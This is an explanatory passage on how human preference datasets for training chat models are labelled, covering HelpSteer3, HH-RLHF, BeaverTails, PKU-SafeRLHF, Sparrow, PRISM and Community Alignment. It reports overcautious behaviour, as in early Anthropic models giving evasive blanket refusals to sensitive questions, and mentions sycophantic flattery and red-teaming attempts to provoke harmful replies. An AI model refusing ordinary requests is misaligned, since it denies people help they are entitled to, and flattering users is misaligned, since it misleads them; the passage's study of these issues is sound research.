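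OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) made the checking easier by training GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages from the pages it found and then write an answer that cites them. A labeler could compare a claim with the quoted passage instead of researching the topic from scratch. In the Everest example, the response that gave the boiling point as 85 °C would have needed a supporting passage. Labelers compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, nearly all to questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The instructions stressed that answers should be relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references.

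These labels record whether a source supports the answer, so a false claim from a respectable-looking page could still pass. But labelers are much more likely to do this check because it takes only a minute or two. The interface also collected more specific annotations, but training used only the overall verdict of better, worse or equally good. The reward model's training data therefore didn't distinguish answers preferred for their sourcing from those preferred for their style.

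### How HelpSteer3's annotators rated a response

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have much more detailed criteria. Lambert's *Preference Data* lists them as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that for the first version, from 2023, NVIDIA tried to avoid the low quality of earlier human labels by giving annotators fuller guidelines, a training course and trial assignments they had to pass. The 2025 version has over 40,000 comparisons covering general requests, science and mathematics, code, and 13 languages other than English.

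Annotators could use a search engine but not an AI model. For each pair of responses, they did the following:

1. Check the prompt against a list of exclusions, and skip it if any applied.
2. Rate each response from 1 to 5 on five axes, and tick boxes for specific defects.
3. Explain each response's helpfulness score in 2 to 10 sentences, without mentioning the other response.
4. Say which response is better and by how much, and justify the choice in a sentence or two.

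| Axis | What a score of 5 means | Defect boxes | Role in the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness/overall | Does what the user wanted, accurately and without padding | None | Comes first |
| Correctness/completeness | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing | Incorrect information; key information missing; missed requirement; unwarranted refusal; outdated | Comes second |
| Coherence/clarity | Clear and consistent throughout | Irrelevant information; repetition; contradiction; awkward phrasing or formatting; change of style; unaddressed false premise, mistake or ambiguity; wrong language | Comes third |
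| Succinct to verbose | Very long for what the prompt asked | None | Breaks ties |
| Simple to complex | Needs postgraduate expertise to follow | None | Breaks remaining ties |

The last two axes describe the response rather than measure its quality, so a 5 isn't better than a 1. For example, a one-word answer can be wrong and still score as perfectly succinct.

HelpSteer3 uses the same axes as *HelpSteer2* (2024) but changes the boxes under them. The earlier version had four boxes under correctness: incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing information and failure to address a false premise. HelpSteer3 moved irrelevance and false premises to clarity and gave missed requirements and unwarranted refusals their own boxes. The code and multilingual annotators also had extra rules, such as marking code down if it lacked useful comments.

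The order of priorities is less strict than it looks, because the overall score already reflects the other axes. An annotator considers correctness when giving that score and again when two overall scores are close. Within correctness, following instructions comes before factual accuracy. This is closer to the order OpenAI used for training InstructGPT than to the one it used for evaluation.

The overall scores should also determine how strong the preference is. A gap of 0 or 1 point means "slightly better", 1 or 2 means "better", and 2 or more means "much better". The ranges overlap, so annotators have some discretion. They couldn't record a tie. If they thought two responses were equally good, they were to mark the shorter one as slightly better, which works against the preference for longer answers that OpenAI's summarization labelers had shown.

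### When the answer with more errors wins

The guidelines include an example about Euro 2024, the men's European football championship. The prompt asks who won it, and there are two responses:

- Response 1: Spain won on 13 July 2024 in Munich.
- Response 2: England won on 14 July 2024 in Berlin.

Spain won on 14 July in Berlin. Response 1 names the right winner but gets the date and city wrong, while Response 2's only error is the winner. Wang and colleagues tell annotators to prefer Response 1 because the user asked who won. Annotators should judge the overall effect of the errors rather than count them.

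An annotator might tick "contains incorrect information" for both responses, so that box doesn't distinguish them. On correctness, Response 1 probably gets a 3, which the guidelines define as a mix of correct and incorrect information. Response 2 probably gets a 1 or 2, since its date and city are right but its answer is wrong. On overall helpfulness, Response 1 might get a 3 and Response 2 a 1. With that two-point gap, the annotator can rate Response 1 either "better" or "much better".

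A program that counted errors would choose England, and ROUGE would also score it highest if the reference were the fully correct sentence. People can choose correctly quite easily by asking themselves what the user wanted to know.

Elsewhere, the guidelines discuss a third possible answer, in which the model says its knowledge stops in May 2023, before the tournament, so it can't name the winner. Annotators should tick the "outdated" box but not lower the correctness score, because the response is open about its limits. This answer should clearly beat "England", but it's less clear whether it should beat "Spain, in Munich". It contains nothing false, but it doesn't tell the user who won, and overall helpfulness comes first. The guidelines don't rank this pair, and many annotators would probably choose "Spain, in Munich".

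### What the written justifications are good for

The justifications follow a strict format. Annotators had to avoid vague statements, lists and the first person, and open with a set phrase such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". This lets an auditor check whether the stated reason fits the stated choice. Similar justifications could have helped Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, when they had to guess why their labelers kept choosing copied text.

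Wang and colleagues searched the justifications for words related to each axis. About 49% contained a word about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and about the same share contained one about clarity. In the science and mathematics subset, the share for correctness was 62%. Words about length, such as "concise" or "detailed", appeared in 31%.

The figure for length is surprisingly high, given that length is supposed to matter only in a tie. Length may have influenced annotators more than the guidelines allow. But "detailed" and "comprehensive" both count as length words, and an annotator who calls a response more comprehensive may well mean that it is more complete, which is part of correctness. The justifications also contain only what annotators chose to write. Someone who picked the longer response because it looked impressive could sincerely explain that it was more accurate.

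### Open or detailed criteria

Open criteria can capture qualities nobody thought to list, which is their main advantage. Nakano and colleagues worried that their detailed criteria for WebGPT might not match what real users care about, so when they compared the model's answers with the top-voted Reddit answers, they hired new contractors and gave them only minimal instructions. These contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. Labelers with the detailed instructions compared the model's answers with those of people using the same browsing tool, and preferred the model's 56% of the time.

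Nakano and colleagues trust the 56% more. They say detailed instructions make comparisons more consistent than minimal ones do, and make it easier to know what criteria people are using. But their detailed criteria left out simplicity, even though they concede that people go to the forum, Explain Like I'm Five, for original, simplified explanations. They didn't want labelers to judge answers on this.

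Another advantage of HH-RLHF comes more from its design than from its wording. Workers judged responses to prompts they had written themselves, so they knew what they wanted, while InstructGPT's labelers mostly had to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. Lambert mentions a doubt, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, that people who judge answers to their own prompts may reward a model for agreeing with them.

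Detailed criteria make mistakes easier to trace. Ouyang and colleagues could connect InstructGPT's hedging to a particular instruction, which the next team can rewrite. When HH-RLHF's workers preferred responses with dead links, there was no such instruction to fix, since the instructions already warned them about links. But a bad rule in a detailed scheme affects every label, while the odd ideas of individual crowdworkers may partly cancel out.

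We can't tell from the evidence which approach is better. Wang and colleagues describe HH-RLHF and OpenAssistant as low-quality, and their reward models reached 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, about ten points above the previous best. But they also used specialist annotators, several labels per pair, strict filtering and responses from stronger models, so we can't tell how much the guidelines contributed. Giving the same pairs to two groups with different instructions would isolate the effect of the guidelines, as Röttger and colleagues did with hateful posts. In the WebGPT comparison, the labelers, the competing answers and the citations differed along with the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say that the effect of different instructions on labels and on the final model needs more study.

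Still, annotators' own judgment adds little when deciding whether a wrong date matters and quite a lot when deciding what makes a story moving, so it seems sensible to set strict criteria for the first and leave the second open. Coyne similarly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and designing the task for each one individually.

### What a helpfulness label leaves out

However detailed the criteria are, they apply only to the prompts that annotators rate. HelpSteer3's annotators had to skip any prompt that:

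- asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice;
- asked for unsafe content, such as illegal activity, sexually explicit material or hate speech;
- asked for song lyrics or other text that might be under copyright, word for word;
- contained a real person's private information;
- asked about the assistant itself, such as its license;
- needed knowledge from after July 2024, internet access, images or a response of more than 2,000 words.

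Annotators had to skip some prompts regardless of the user's intention. The guidelines give the examples of a novelist whose hero has to build a bomb to escape from prison, and of someone who wants an imaginary dialogue between a psychologist and a patient who self-harms.

These exclusions have good reasons. Rating medical advice properly takes medical knowledge, and Wang and colleagues wanted to protect annotators and avoid the risks of training on unsafe requests. But the dataset has almost no information on when an assistant should refuse, because the prompts that would justify a refusal were excluded and the only box about refusals is for unwarranted ones. A reward model trained on these labels alone would probably learn to penalize refusals.

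HH-RLHF suggests that this is a real danger. Its longer instructions told workers that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. But reward models trained mainly on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and assistants trained only for helpfulness were far easier to talk into bad behaviour. An instruction about refusal has little effect if most of the prompts are ordinary requests for help.

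Honesty is also only partly covered. Ouyang and colleagues point out that measuring honesty would mean comparing what a model writes with what it believes. They could not see its beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether its statements are true. A lucky guess presented as knowledge is truthful in this sense but not very honest.

Anthropic's annotation scheme is the loosest, but it handles honesty about being an AI better than HelpSteer3's, which is the most detailed. Anthropic told workers not to reward a model for claiming to have looked something up, or for saying that its son Cody is good with animals. It also suggested that they ask the model whether it has a family. HelpSteer3's annotators skipped questions about the assistant, so the dataset has few labels on how an assistant should describe itself.

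Flattery is harder to write a criterion for. Lambert notes that the tendency to reward it comes from people and often falls outside the criteria a designer would think to include. HelpSteer3 has a box for failing to correct a mistake in the prompt, which should catch some cases where a model goes along with a user's error. But if a user shares a mediocre poem and the model calls it a masterpiece, none of the twelve boxes obviously fits.

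## Labelling harm separately from helpfulness

Someone asks a chatbot how to get rid of a wasp nest in the attic tonight. Response A gives full instructions for doing it alone with a ladder and a can of spray. Response B explains why that is risky and suggests shutting the attic and calling a pest controller in the morning. A is more useful and B is safer, so which is better depends on how much each quality counts.

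Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, care about both qualities and agree on every score out of 10. Ana gives helpfulness 70% of the weight and Ben gives it 40%:

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Ana's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 8 | 4 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Response B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

Ana picks A and Ben picks B. With these scores, the choice flips when helpfulness has 4/7 of the weight, or about 57%. If the dataset stores only the winner, their split vote looks like careless labelling. A reward model trained on many such votes learns roughly the average weighting of whoever the developers happened to hire, and changing that weighting requires new labels. If Ana and Ben instead judge helpfulness and harm separately, they agree on both, and the developers can set the weights themselves.

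### What the separate schemes ask

In the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers tried to make the model misbehave, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. At each turn they marked the more harmful of two replies, and the other reply counts as the preferred one in training. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had annotators first decide whether each answer was safe, using a list of harm categories, and then rank the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), from much the same group at Peking University, added severity levels. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), the paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, gave each participant a single rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice". The participant tried to make Sparrow break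 the rule and then reported whether it had.

| Scheme | Question about harm | Categories | Size | Reported agreement | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Which reply is more harmful? | None | About 44,000 comparisons | About 63% between researchers and workers, both parts together | Yes |
| BeaverTails | Is this answer safe, given the question? Which answer is safer? | 14 | 333,963 safety labels; 361,903 comparisons | 82% on safe or unsafe; 61% on which is safer | Yes, for non-commercial use |
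| PKU-SafeRLHF | The same, plus how severe the harm is | 19, with three severity levels | 265,000 labelled answers; 166,800 comparisons | 84% between workers and researchers, question not specified | Yes, for non-commercial use |
| Sparrow | Did the model break this rule? | 23 rules | 14,576 conversations | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 | Only 200 sample conversations |

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes another scheme. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for helpfulness and safety combined, but released none of them. When comparing responses for safety, annotators also recorded whether both were safe, both were unsafe or only the preferred one was safe. Meta left out pairs where the preferred response was unsafe and the other was safe, because it assumed that people prefer safer responses. When only one response is safe, this rule settles Ana and Ben's disagreement in advance in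 favour of the safe one.

"Harmful" means different things in these datasets. Bai and colleagues left it mostly to the crowdworkers, but they also sent a select group some tips, one of which was to treat confident factual errors as harmful. Some of HH-RLHF's harm labels may therefore record inaccuracy. The BeaverTails guidelines count a false statement as unsafe only if it bears on safety, law or morality. Their example of a dangerous error is an answer that 4,000 mg of salt is safe to eat if you limit your other intake. But the World Health Organization recommends staying under 5 grams a day, so the answer is roughly right. (The guidelines may have meant sodium.)

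### Specific questions and agreement

Glaese and colleagues tested whether raters agree more when the questions are narrow. They collected 1,078 conversations in which participants tried to provoke either a violation of one rule or harm in general. Two other raters then judged each conversation against every rule, including a catch-all rule against harmful statements. The researchers measured agreement with alpha, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. Alpha was 0.53 when they merged the specific rules into one verdict on whether the model had broken any of them, and 0.37 for the catch-all rule. The conversations were the same, so the wording of the question probably explains most of the gap.

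Narrow rules also gave better training data. A classifier given the text of each rule scored 0.85 at detecting violations, while a general harm classifier trained on the same labels scored 0.77. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure.

BeaverTails reached a similar conclusion by accident. For the first two weeks, its annotators judged safety and ranked the answers in one step. They disagreed so much with the researchers about what counts as a harmless reply to a harmful question that much of the ranking data was unusable. Splitting the task in two, and having annotators check for 14 specific harms first, raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%.

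The final BeaverTails rankings are still noisy. Agreement on which answer is safer was 61%, only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement, while agreement on whether an answer is safe was 82%, nearly two-thirds of the way. Since the guidelines require every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one, much of the disagreement over rankings is probably about pairs where both answers are safe or both are unsafe. Anyone reusing the data should trust the safety labels more than the rankings.

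PKU-SafeRLHF has higher agreement figures, but they don't measure agreement between people judging independently. Annotators saw GPT-4's recommended label and its analysis of each answer while refining their judgement. GPT-4 also inspected a fifth of the finished labels, and a batch went back for relabelling if fewer than 80% passed. This process partly explains the 82% agreement between workers and GPT-4. Ji and colleagues say they used GPT-4 because people labelling alone had been inconsistent even after extensive training, and human inspectors had become the main bottleneck. Those are fair reasons, but the labels still mix direct human judgement with AI judgement, and higher agreement doesn't show that they are more accurate.

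### Training on two sets of labels

The simplest method is to mix the helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and train one reward model on them, as Anthropic did. A model trained mainly on one set fails on the other, but Bai and colleagues found that a model trained on both could learn when to help and when to refuse. Larger models were also less sensitive to the proportions of the two sets.

Sparrow had separate models for preference and for rules. Its reward was the preference score plus the average rule score, after rescaling, with a small penalty for length and a large one for bad formatting. An average can hide a serious violation. If Sparrow keeps 22 rules perfectly and completely breaks the 23rd, the average only falls from 1 to 0.96. Ji and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they tried 14 harm classifiers as a safety signal for their own model. The model trained against the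 highest of the 14 scores beat the original on harmlessness 65% of the time, compared with 59% for the model trained against the average.

Their main method uses a constraint instead. It works like this:

1. Train a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings.
2. Train a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and the safe-or-unsafe labels. Rankings alone can't say where safety begins, because they fix only the differences between costs. The safety labels fix this by pushing unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it.
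3. Train the policy to maximize R − λC, where λ (lambda) is a penalty that can't go below zero. Training raises λ while the average cost is above zero and lowers it when the average is below.

Suppose Response A to the wasp question has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while B has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With λ at 0, A scores 3 and B scores 1. With λ at 1, both score 2, and with λ at 2, A scores 1 and B scores 3. So the developers set a limit on harm, and training adjusts λ to meet it. But the limit applies to the average over all prompts, so a policy can satisfy it while giving some dangerous answers.

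Llama 2 also had two reward models, but switched between them. It used the safety score if the prompt was risky or the response's safety score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

There is some evidence that separate labels produce better models. In this table, each cell shows how often the trained model beat the original on helpfulness, then on harmlessness:

| Dataset and starting model | One combined preference | Separate preferences |
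|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Alpaca-7B | 65% / 69% | 86% / 83% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca1 | 81% / 86% | 87% / 87% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca2 | 84% / 89% | 87% / 94% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Alpaca3 | 83% / 87% | 88% / 93% |

Separate labels did better every time, though the gains in the second project were much smaller. Only the models with separate labels were trained with the constraint, so some of the gain may come from the constraint. The teams that made the datasets also ran both comparisons themselves. Separate labels also give developers flexibility, which is at least as important a reason to use them. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), for example, Anthropic could train its starting models on helpfulness labels alone and make them harmless by another method.

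That flexibility carries a risk, because training on the helpfulness labels alone rewards competent help with crime. BeaverTails told annotators to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness, so a more detailed and workable plan for a crime ranks higher. In one pair from PKU-SafeRLHF, both answers explain how to break into a government database. Annotators marked answer A as more helpful and answer B as less harmful, and rated both as severe harm. These labels make sense when used alongside a cost model.

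### Evasive refusals

A model can get a good harmlessness score by refusing everything. Earlier in Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy, for example, to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to their labelling task. A bare refusal is easy to learn and hard to beat when labellers judge only which reply is more harmful. And because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply, the data had few examples of handling a bad request well after the first turn. They wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it.

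They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during RLHF, and recommended that other teams ask workers to choose the better reply. But when workers in early trials had to provoke the model while picking its least harmful reply, some got confused and mislabelled the data.

Under the BeaverTails guidelines, a flat refusal is safe, but an answer that adds advice, facts or legal guidance ranks as safer. PKU-SafeRLHF also ranks the fuller refusal higher, but on helpfulness, because it contains more information.

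BeaverTails reports that models trained on HH-RLHF often declined to answer or gave too little detail. But the test started from Alpaca-7B, which also generated the answers in the BeaverTails dataset, and this gave BeaverTails an advantage. Bai and colleagues had a good reason to collect the worst replies, since they wanted to explore fully how people could exploit the model. The data suits that purpose better than teaching a model what to do instead.

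### Missing categories and missing context

No list of rules covers every harm. When participants tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harm that none of Sparrow's specific rules covered. Glaese and colleagues don't claim that their rules are complete, and suggest keeping a general question about harm to find new ones. Sparrow also improved little on some of its existing rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice. One likely reason is that the researchers collected less data on sensitive rules to protect the raters. Another is that many people who chose the best reply had never seen the rules, so they may have unknowingly rewarded violations.

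Severity levels can also mislead. PKU-SafeRLHF defines severity largely by how many people a harm affects and who has to respond to it. Harm that kills individuals can be "moderate", because "severe" is for harm to groups. In one worked example, a pupil asks how to punish a schoolmate by force and the model suggests beating him with an iron rod. The guidelines call this minor harm, so a developer who filters out only severe answers would keep it.

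Annotators could also leave out a category if another harm in the same answer was much worse, so a missing label doesn't mean the harm is absent. Some categories reflect particular political norms. For example, expressing a wish to overthrow the government counts as moderate harm to national security, even if nobody acts on it.

Judging a response without its prompt causes a different kind of error. In a BeaverTails example, a user makes an antisemitic claim and the model replies "I agree!" The reply is harmless on its own but clearly unsafe in context. A good answer can also remove the danger from a bad question. Both Peking University datasets therefore label the question and answer together.

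Tools that look for abusive language similarly miss harmful text that contains no abuse, such as polite instructions for bribing an official. On PKU-SafeRLHF's test data, Google's Perspective API caught 11% of the unsafe pairs. The dataset team's classifier caught 94%, but it was trained on that team's labels, and Perspective measures toxicity rather than help with crime.

### Audits and reuse in 2026

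In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict HH-RLHF's labels. None reached 0.74 from the text alone, where guessing scores 0.5. Adding four measurements (length, toxicity, whether the response is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt) raised the best score to 0.84. Each measurement had a weak effect alone, and the combinations mattered more. This would make sense if a refusal tends to win in the harmlessness part and lose in the helpfulness part, which is a reason to audit the two parts separately. The result doesn't show that the labels are wrong, since a good annotator would also care about refusals and toxicity.

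Relabelled copies of a dataset also need checking for proxy labels. BeaverTails' original labels are direct judgements, but for some of its experiments, *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) replaced them in a subset of 10,000 examples with proxy labels from the trained reward and cost models that came with the dataset.

Researchers still use these datasets, though sometimes mainly for their prompts and responses. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took pairs from HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and four other public datasets. They relabelled the pairs for 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's models should behave. They wanted 4,000 pairs per value in which one response was clearly better on that value, but the six datasets together didn't have enough for 17 of the values.

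## Deciding whose judgement the labels record

When Ana and Ben give the wasp replies separate scores for helpfulness and safety, the developers decide how much each quality counts. The developers could instead ask a pest controller how dangerous the do-it-yourself method is, or let a cross-section of the public decide what a chatbot should tell people. Each option requires different annotators and different questions. Coyne describes three roles that annotators can have, and argues that projects often mix them without noticing.

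### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. They try to answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they think is wrong.

When labels serve as evidence, annotators tell the designers something the designers don't already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive. The designers can disagree with the evidence, but it would be irrational to ignore it.

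Under authority, annotators settle the question as members of the public, and their answer counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. A lone crowdworker has no such standing, so Coyne requires the group to be a random or representative selection of the population and says the designers probably have to consent to its authority. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

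| Role | Whom to recruit | Example question | How to check the labels | What to do with a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' answers, or with each other | Take the majority |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Compare annotators with each other | Usually take the majority |
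| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Don't use agreement or the designers' answers | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Don't use agreement or the designers' answers | Choose a fair rule; majority vote is the usual default |

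Suppose ten annotators read a joke about an accent, and seven find it harmless while three find it offensive. Under extension, the designers compare these answers with their own and correct anyone who disagreed, even if that is the majority. If they want to know what the community thinks, they record that 30% took offence. Under authority, they need a voting rule. A majority vote would allow the joke, but if the three who objected are the only ones with that accent, their votes may deserve more weight.

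Whether instructions are prescriptive or descriptive doesn't determine whose judgement the labels record. "Do you find this offensive?" is descriptive, but the answer could be one response in a poll or one vote in a binding decision.

The need for a varied group of annotators also depends on their role. Extension gives no reason to want one. If the labels record a community's views, the group should match the population. If they record facts about harm, Coyne thinks variety matters more than exact proportions, because the people a harm affects are often the ones who can foresee it.

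### Mixing the roles

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they chose labelers partly by how often the labelers agreed with them, with a soft cutoff at 75%. HH-RLHF is closer to evidence, because Bai and colleagues let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne also classes Sparrow as evidence, because whether a reply gives financial advice is more or less a factual question.

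The main example of authority is jury learning, a 2022 method from Mitchell Gordon and colleagues. It models each annotator in a dataset separately, so a developer can choose which people or groups decide a case, and in what proportions. It is an awkward example of authority because developers can choose jurors who will give the verdict they want. Coyne's conditions seem to require a representative jury, or at least one chosen by someone other than the developer.

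Authority and extension can't be combined, because a team can't present its annotators as the voice of the public while removing the ones who disagree with the team. A company that does this and advertises the result as the public's decision may appear to have passed on responsibility for harm when it is still responsible. In a milder conflict, Anthropic relied on its workers' own judgement but ran a Slack channel where they could discuss hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted that judgement, though it may have been necessary in practice.

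Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People can accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to be right and because the jurors were ordinary people picked at random.

Coyne recommends choosing a role for each quality rather than for a whole dataset:

- Whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral has no right answer, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks, so extension is appropriate.
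- Whether a drug dose is correct calls for evidence from people who know.
- Whether it is offensive to repeat a word from a popular song calls for evidence about the community's standards.
- Whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer, calls for authority.

The election example is the most doubtful. Although Coyne accepts that who won is a matter of fact, he argues that a chatbot's refusal to say raises questions of democratic legitimacy. But a representative group might well vote for refusal, and the chatbot would then refuse to confirm a plain fact. Handing a decision to such a group also spreads responsibility for it, and Coyne notes that it may be better for developers to stay clearly accountable.

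### PRISM: ratings linked to the people who gave them

A dataset can't show what a community thinks if nobody knows who gave the labels. HH-RLHF, for example, doesn't identify the worker behind each choice. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. Each participant went through the same steps:

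1. They filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave.
2. They started six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived.
3. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it.
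4. The conversation continued with the top-rated model for at least one more turn, and the participant now rated two replies from that model.
5. Afterwards they rated how well the model had done on qualities such as factuality, safety and reflecting their values, and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. They then wrote feedback on the conversation as a whole.

Participants had no guidelines on what makes a reply good. The researchers told the models to keep replies to about 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't affect the ratings.

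The US and UK samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 country-specific studies, with quotas to stop Europe and North America from dominating. Everyone took part in English, and the full sample still leans white, Western and educated. In Coyne's terms, the two national samples are decent evidence of what those populations like, but they would have authority only if a developer agreed to be bound by them.

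People's backgrounds predicted their topics to some extent. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel. But people from different backgrounds asked many of the same questions and still disagreed about the replies.

The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among people in the US, a small Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be noise, because the order of the top models also varied considerably across random samples of 100 people.

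Kirk and colleagues also simulated a small group picking one model for everybody. In the US sample, all-male groups tended to pick models that suited the whole population less well than those picked by groups drawn from everyone. Groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the population slightly better on average than those picked by representative groups of 100, but suited people who weren't white less well. No model suited everyone. The most popular one in the US had a 45% chance of being the favourite in a set of four, compared with 25% by chance.

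### Why ordinary replies are too alike

Recruiting varied people doesn't help much if the replies they choose between all express the same values. For example, a grieving user who wants a religious answer can't choose one if every reply offers secular condolences.

Zhang and colleagues measured how common this problem is. They used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four replies: one for each end of a dimension, one balanced reply, and an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama 3.3.

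People within every country varied widely. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models, whose English replies were almost all secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the region the models covered. Replies in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, and some models' replies in Hindi were more traditional.

The main analysis leaves out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama reply, so it shows which values people favoured among the specially written replies. The 41% therefore doesn't mean that the other 59% dislike what chatbots normally write.

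The usual way to get four replies is to sample a model four times, with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, only 15% of these sets contained at least one traditional reply. This is what would happen if each reply had a 4% chance of being traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. At that rate, an annotator would need to read about 22 replies to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably help.

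Zhang and colleagues solved this with far fewer resources by asking one model to write all four replies together and make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply from 30% to 53%.

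They also tested whether a model could learn values from such sets. GPT-4o picked whichever of two replies to a PRISM opening prompt better fitted a given value, and they trained models on its choices. Training on ordinary replies, even PRISM's own from 21 different models, barely increased how much the models expressed the value. After training on negatively correlated replies, the models beat their original versions roughly 70% to 90% of the time, with GPT-4o again as the judge.

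This is good evidence that the replies limit what a model can learn from a dataset. But GPT-4o simulated an annotator who cares about only one value, and real annotators also notice mistakes and bad writing. Replies written to differ from each other may also be less natural than ordinary ones, and the instruction leaves it to the model which values count as diverse.

### The Community Alignment dataset

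Zhang and colleagues then used this method to collect Community Alignment, with different annotators from those in the YouGov survey. In the first turn of each conversation, people chose the best of four replies, three of them deliberately varied and one an ordinary Llama reply.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
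| Balanced samples | US and UK | Subsets in all five countries, 2,215 people in total |
| Labels | 68,371 ratings across 27,172 sets of replies | 233,319 choices |
| Not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Typical number of conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Several people judging the same replies | No | At least 10 people on each of 2,582 sets |
| Written comments | On the conversation as a whole | On the choice itself, for 44% of choices |
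| Pay per hour | £9 | $28 to $90, depending on country and education |

Community Alignment is better than PRISM for measuring disagreement, because its annotators often judged the same replies. In PRISM, two people's ratings may differ only because they had different conversations. But PRISM covers far more countries and includes a survey of what each person thought they wanted from a model before they used one.

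### Whether these preferences measure values

Someone who prefers a reply may agree with its values or just find it clearer. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examines which reason is more common in PRISM. It covers only conversations about values or controversies, where values should matter most.

They took people with at least three such conversations, picked 200 of them at random and kept all their eligible conversations. GPT-5.4 then read each person's written feedback and labelled the reasons it gave for preferring some replies over others. It could choose any number of seven reasons, or none, and had instructions not to guess at unstated ones. The results cover 775 conversations:

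| Reason | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factuality | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Presenting several viewpoints | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

People mentioned values in about 88 of the 775 conversations. Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 extract the values expressed in the chosen and rejected replies, and divided the pairs into four groups by how far apart those values were. If people were choosing by values, they should mention them more often as the gap widens. They mentioned values in 5.7% of conversations in the group with the smallest gap, then in 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4% as the gap grew.

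Yao and colleagues conclude that general quality mostly determines these preferences. That may be right, but the 11.4% is weaker evidence than it looks, mainly because Kirk and colleagues asked people what was good, bad or missing in the conversation as a whole, and what an ideal one would look like, but not why they chose a reply. Someone could choose a reply because it matched their religious beliefs and then write that the answers were too short.

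The categories also overlap. A devout person may call a reply "helpful" because it takes faith seriously, and the classifier would probably count this as helpfulness. Yao and colleagues don't describe checking GPT-5.4's labels against a human reader's. They say the labels record stated reasons rather than causes.

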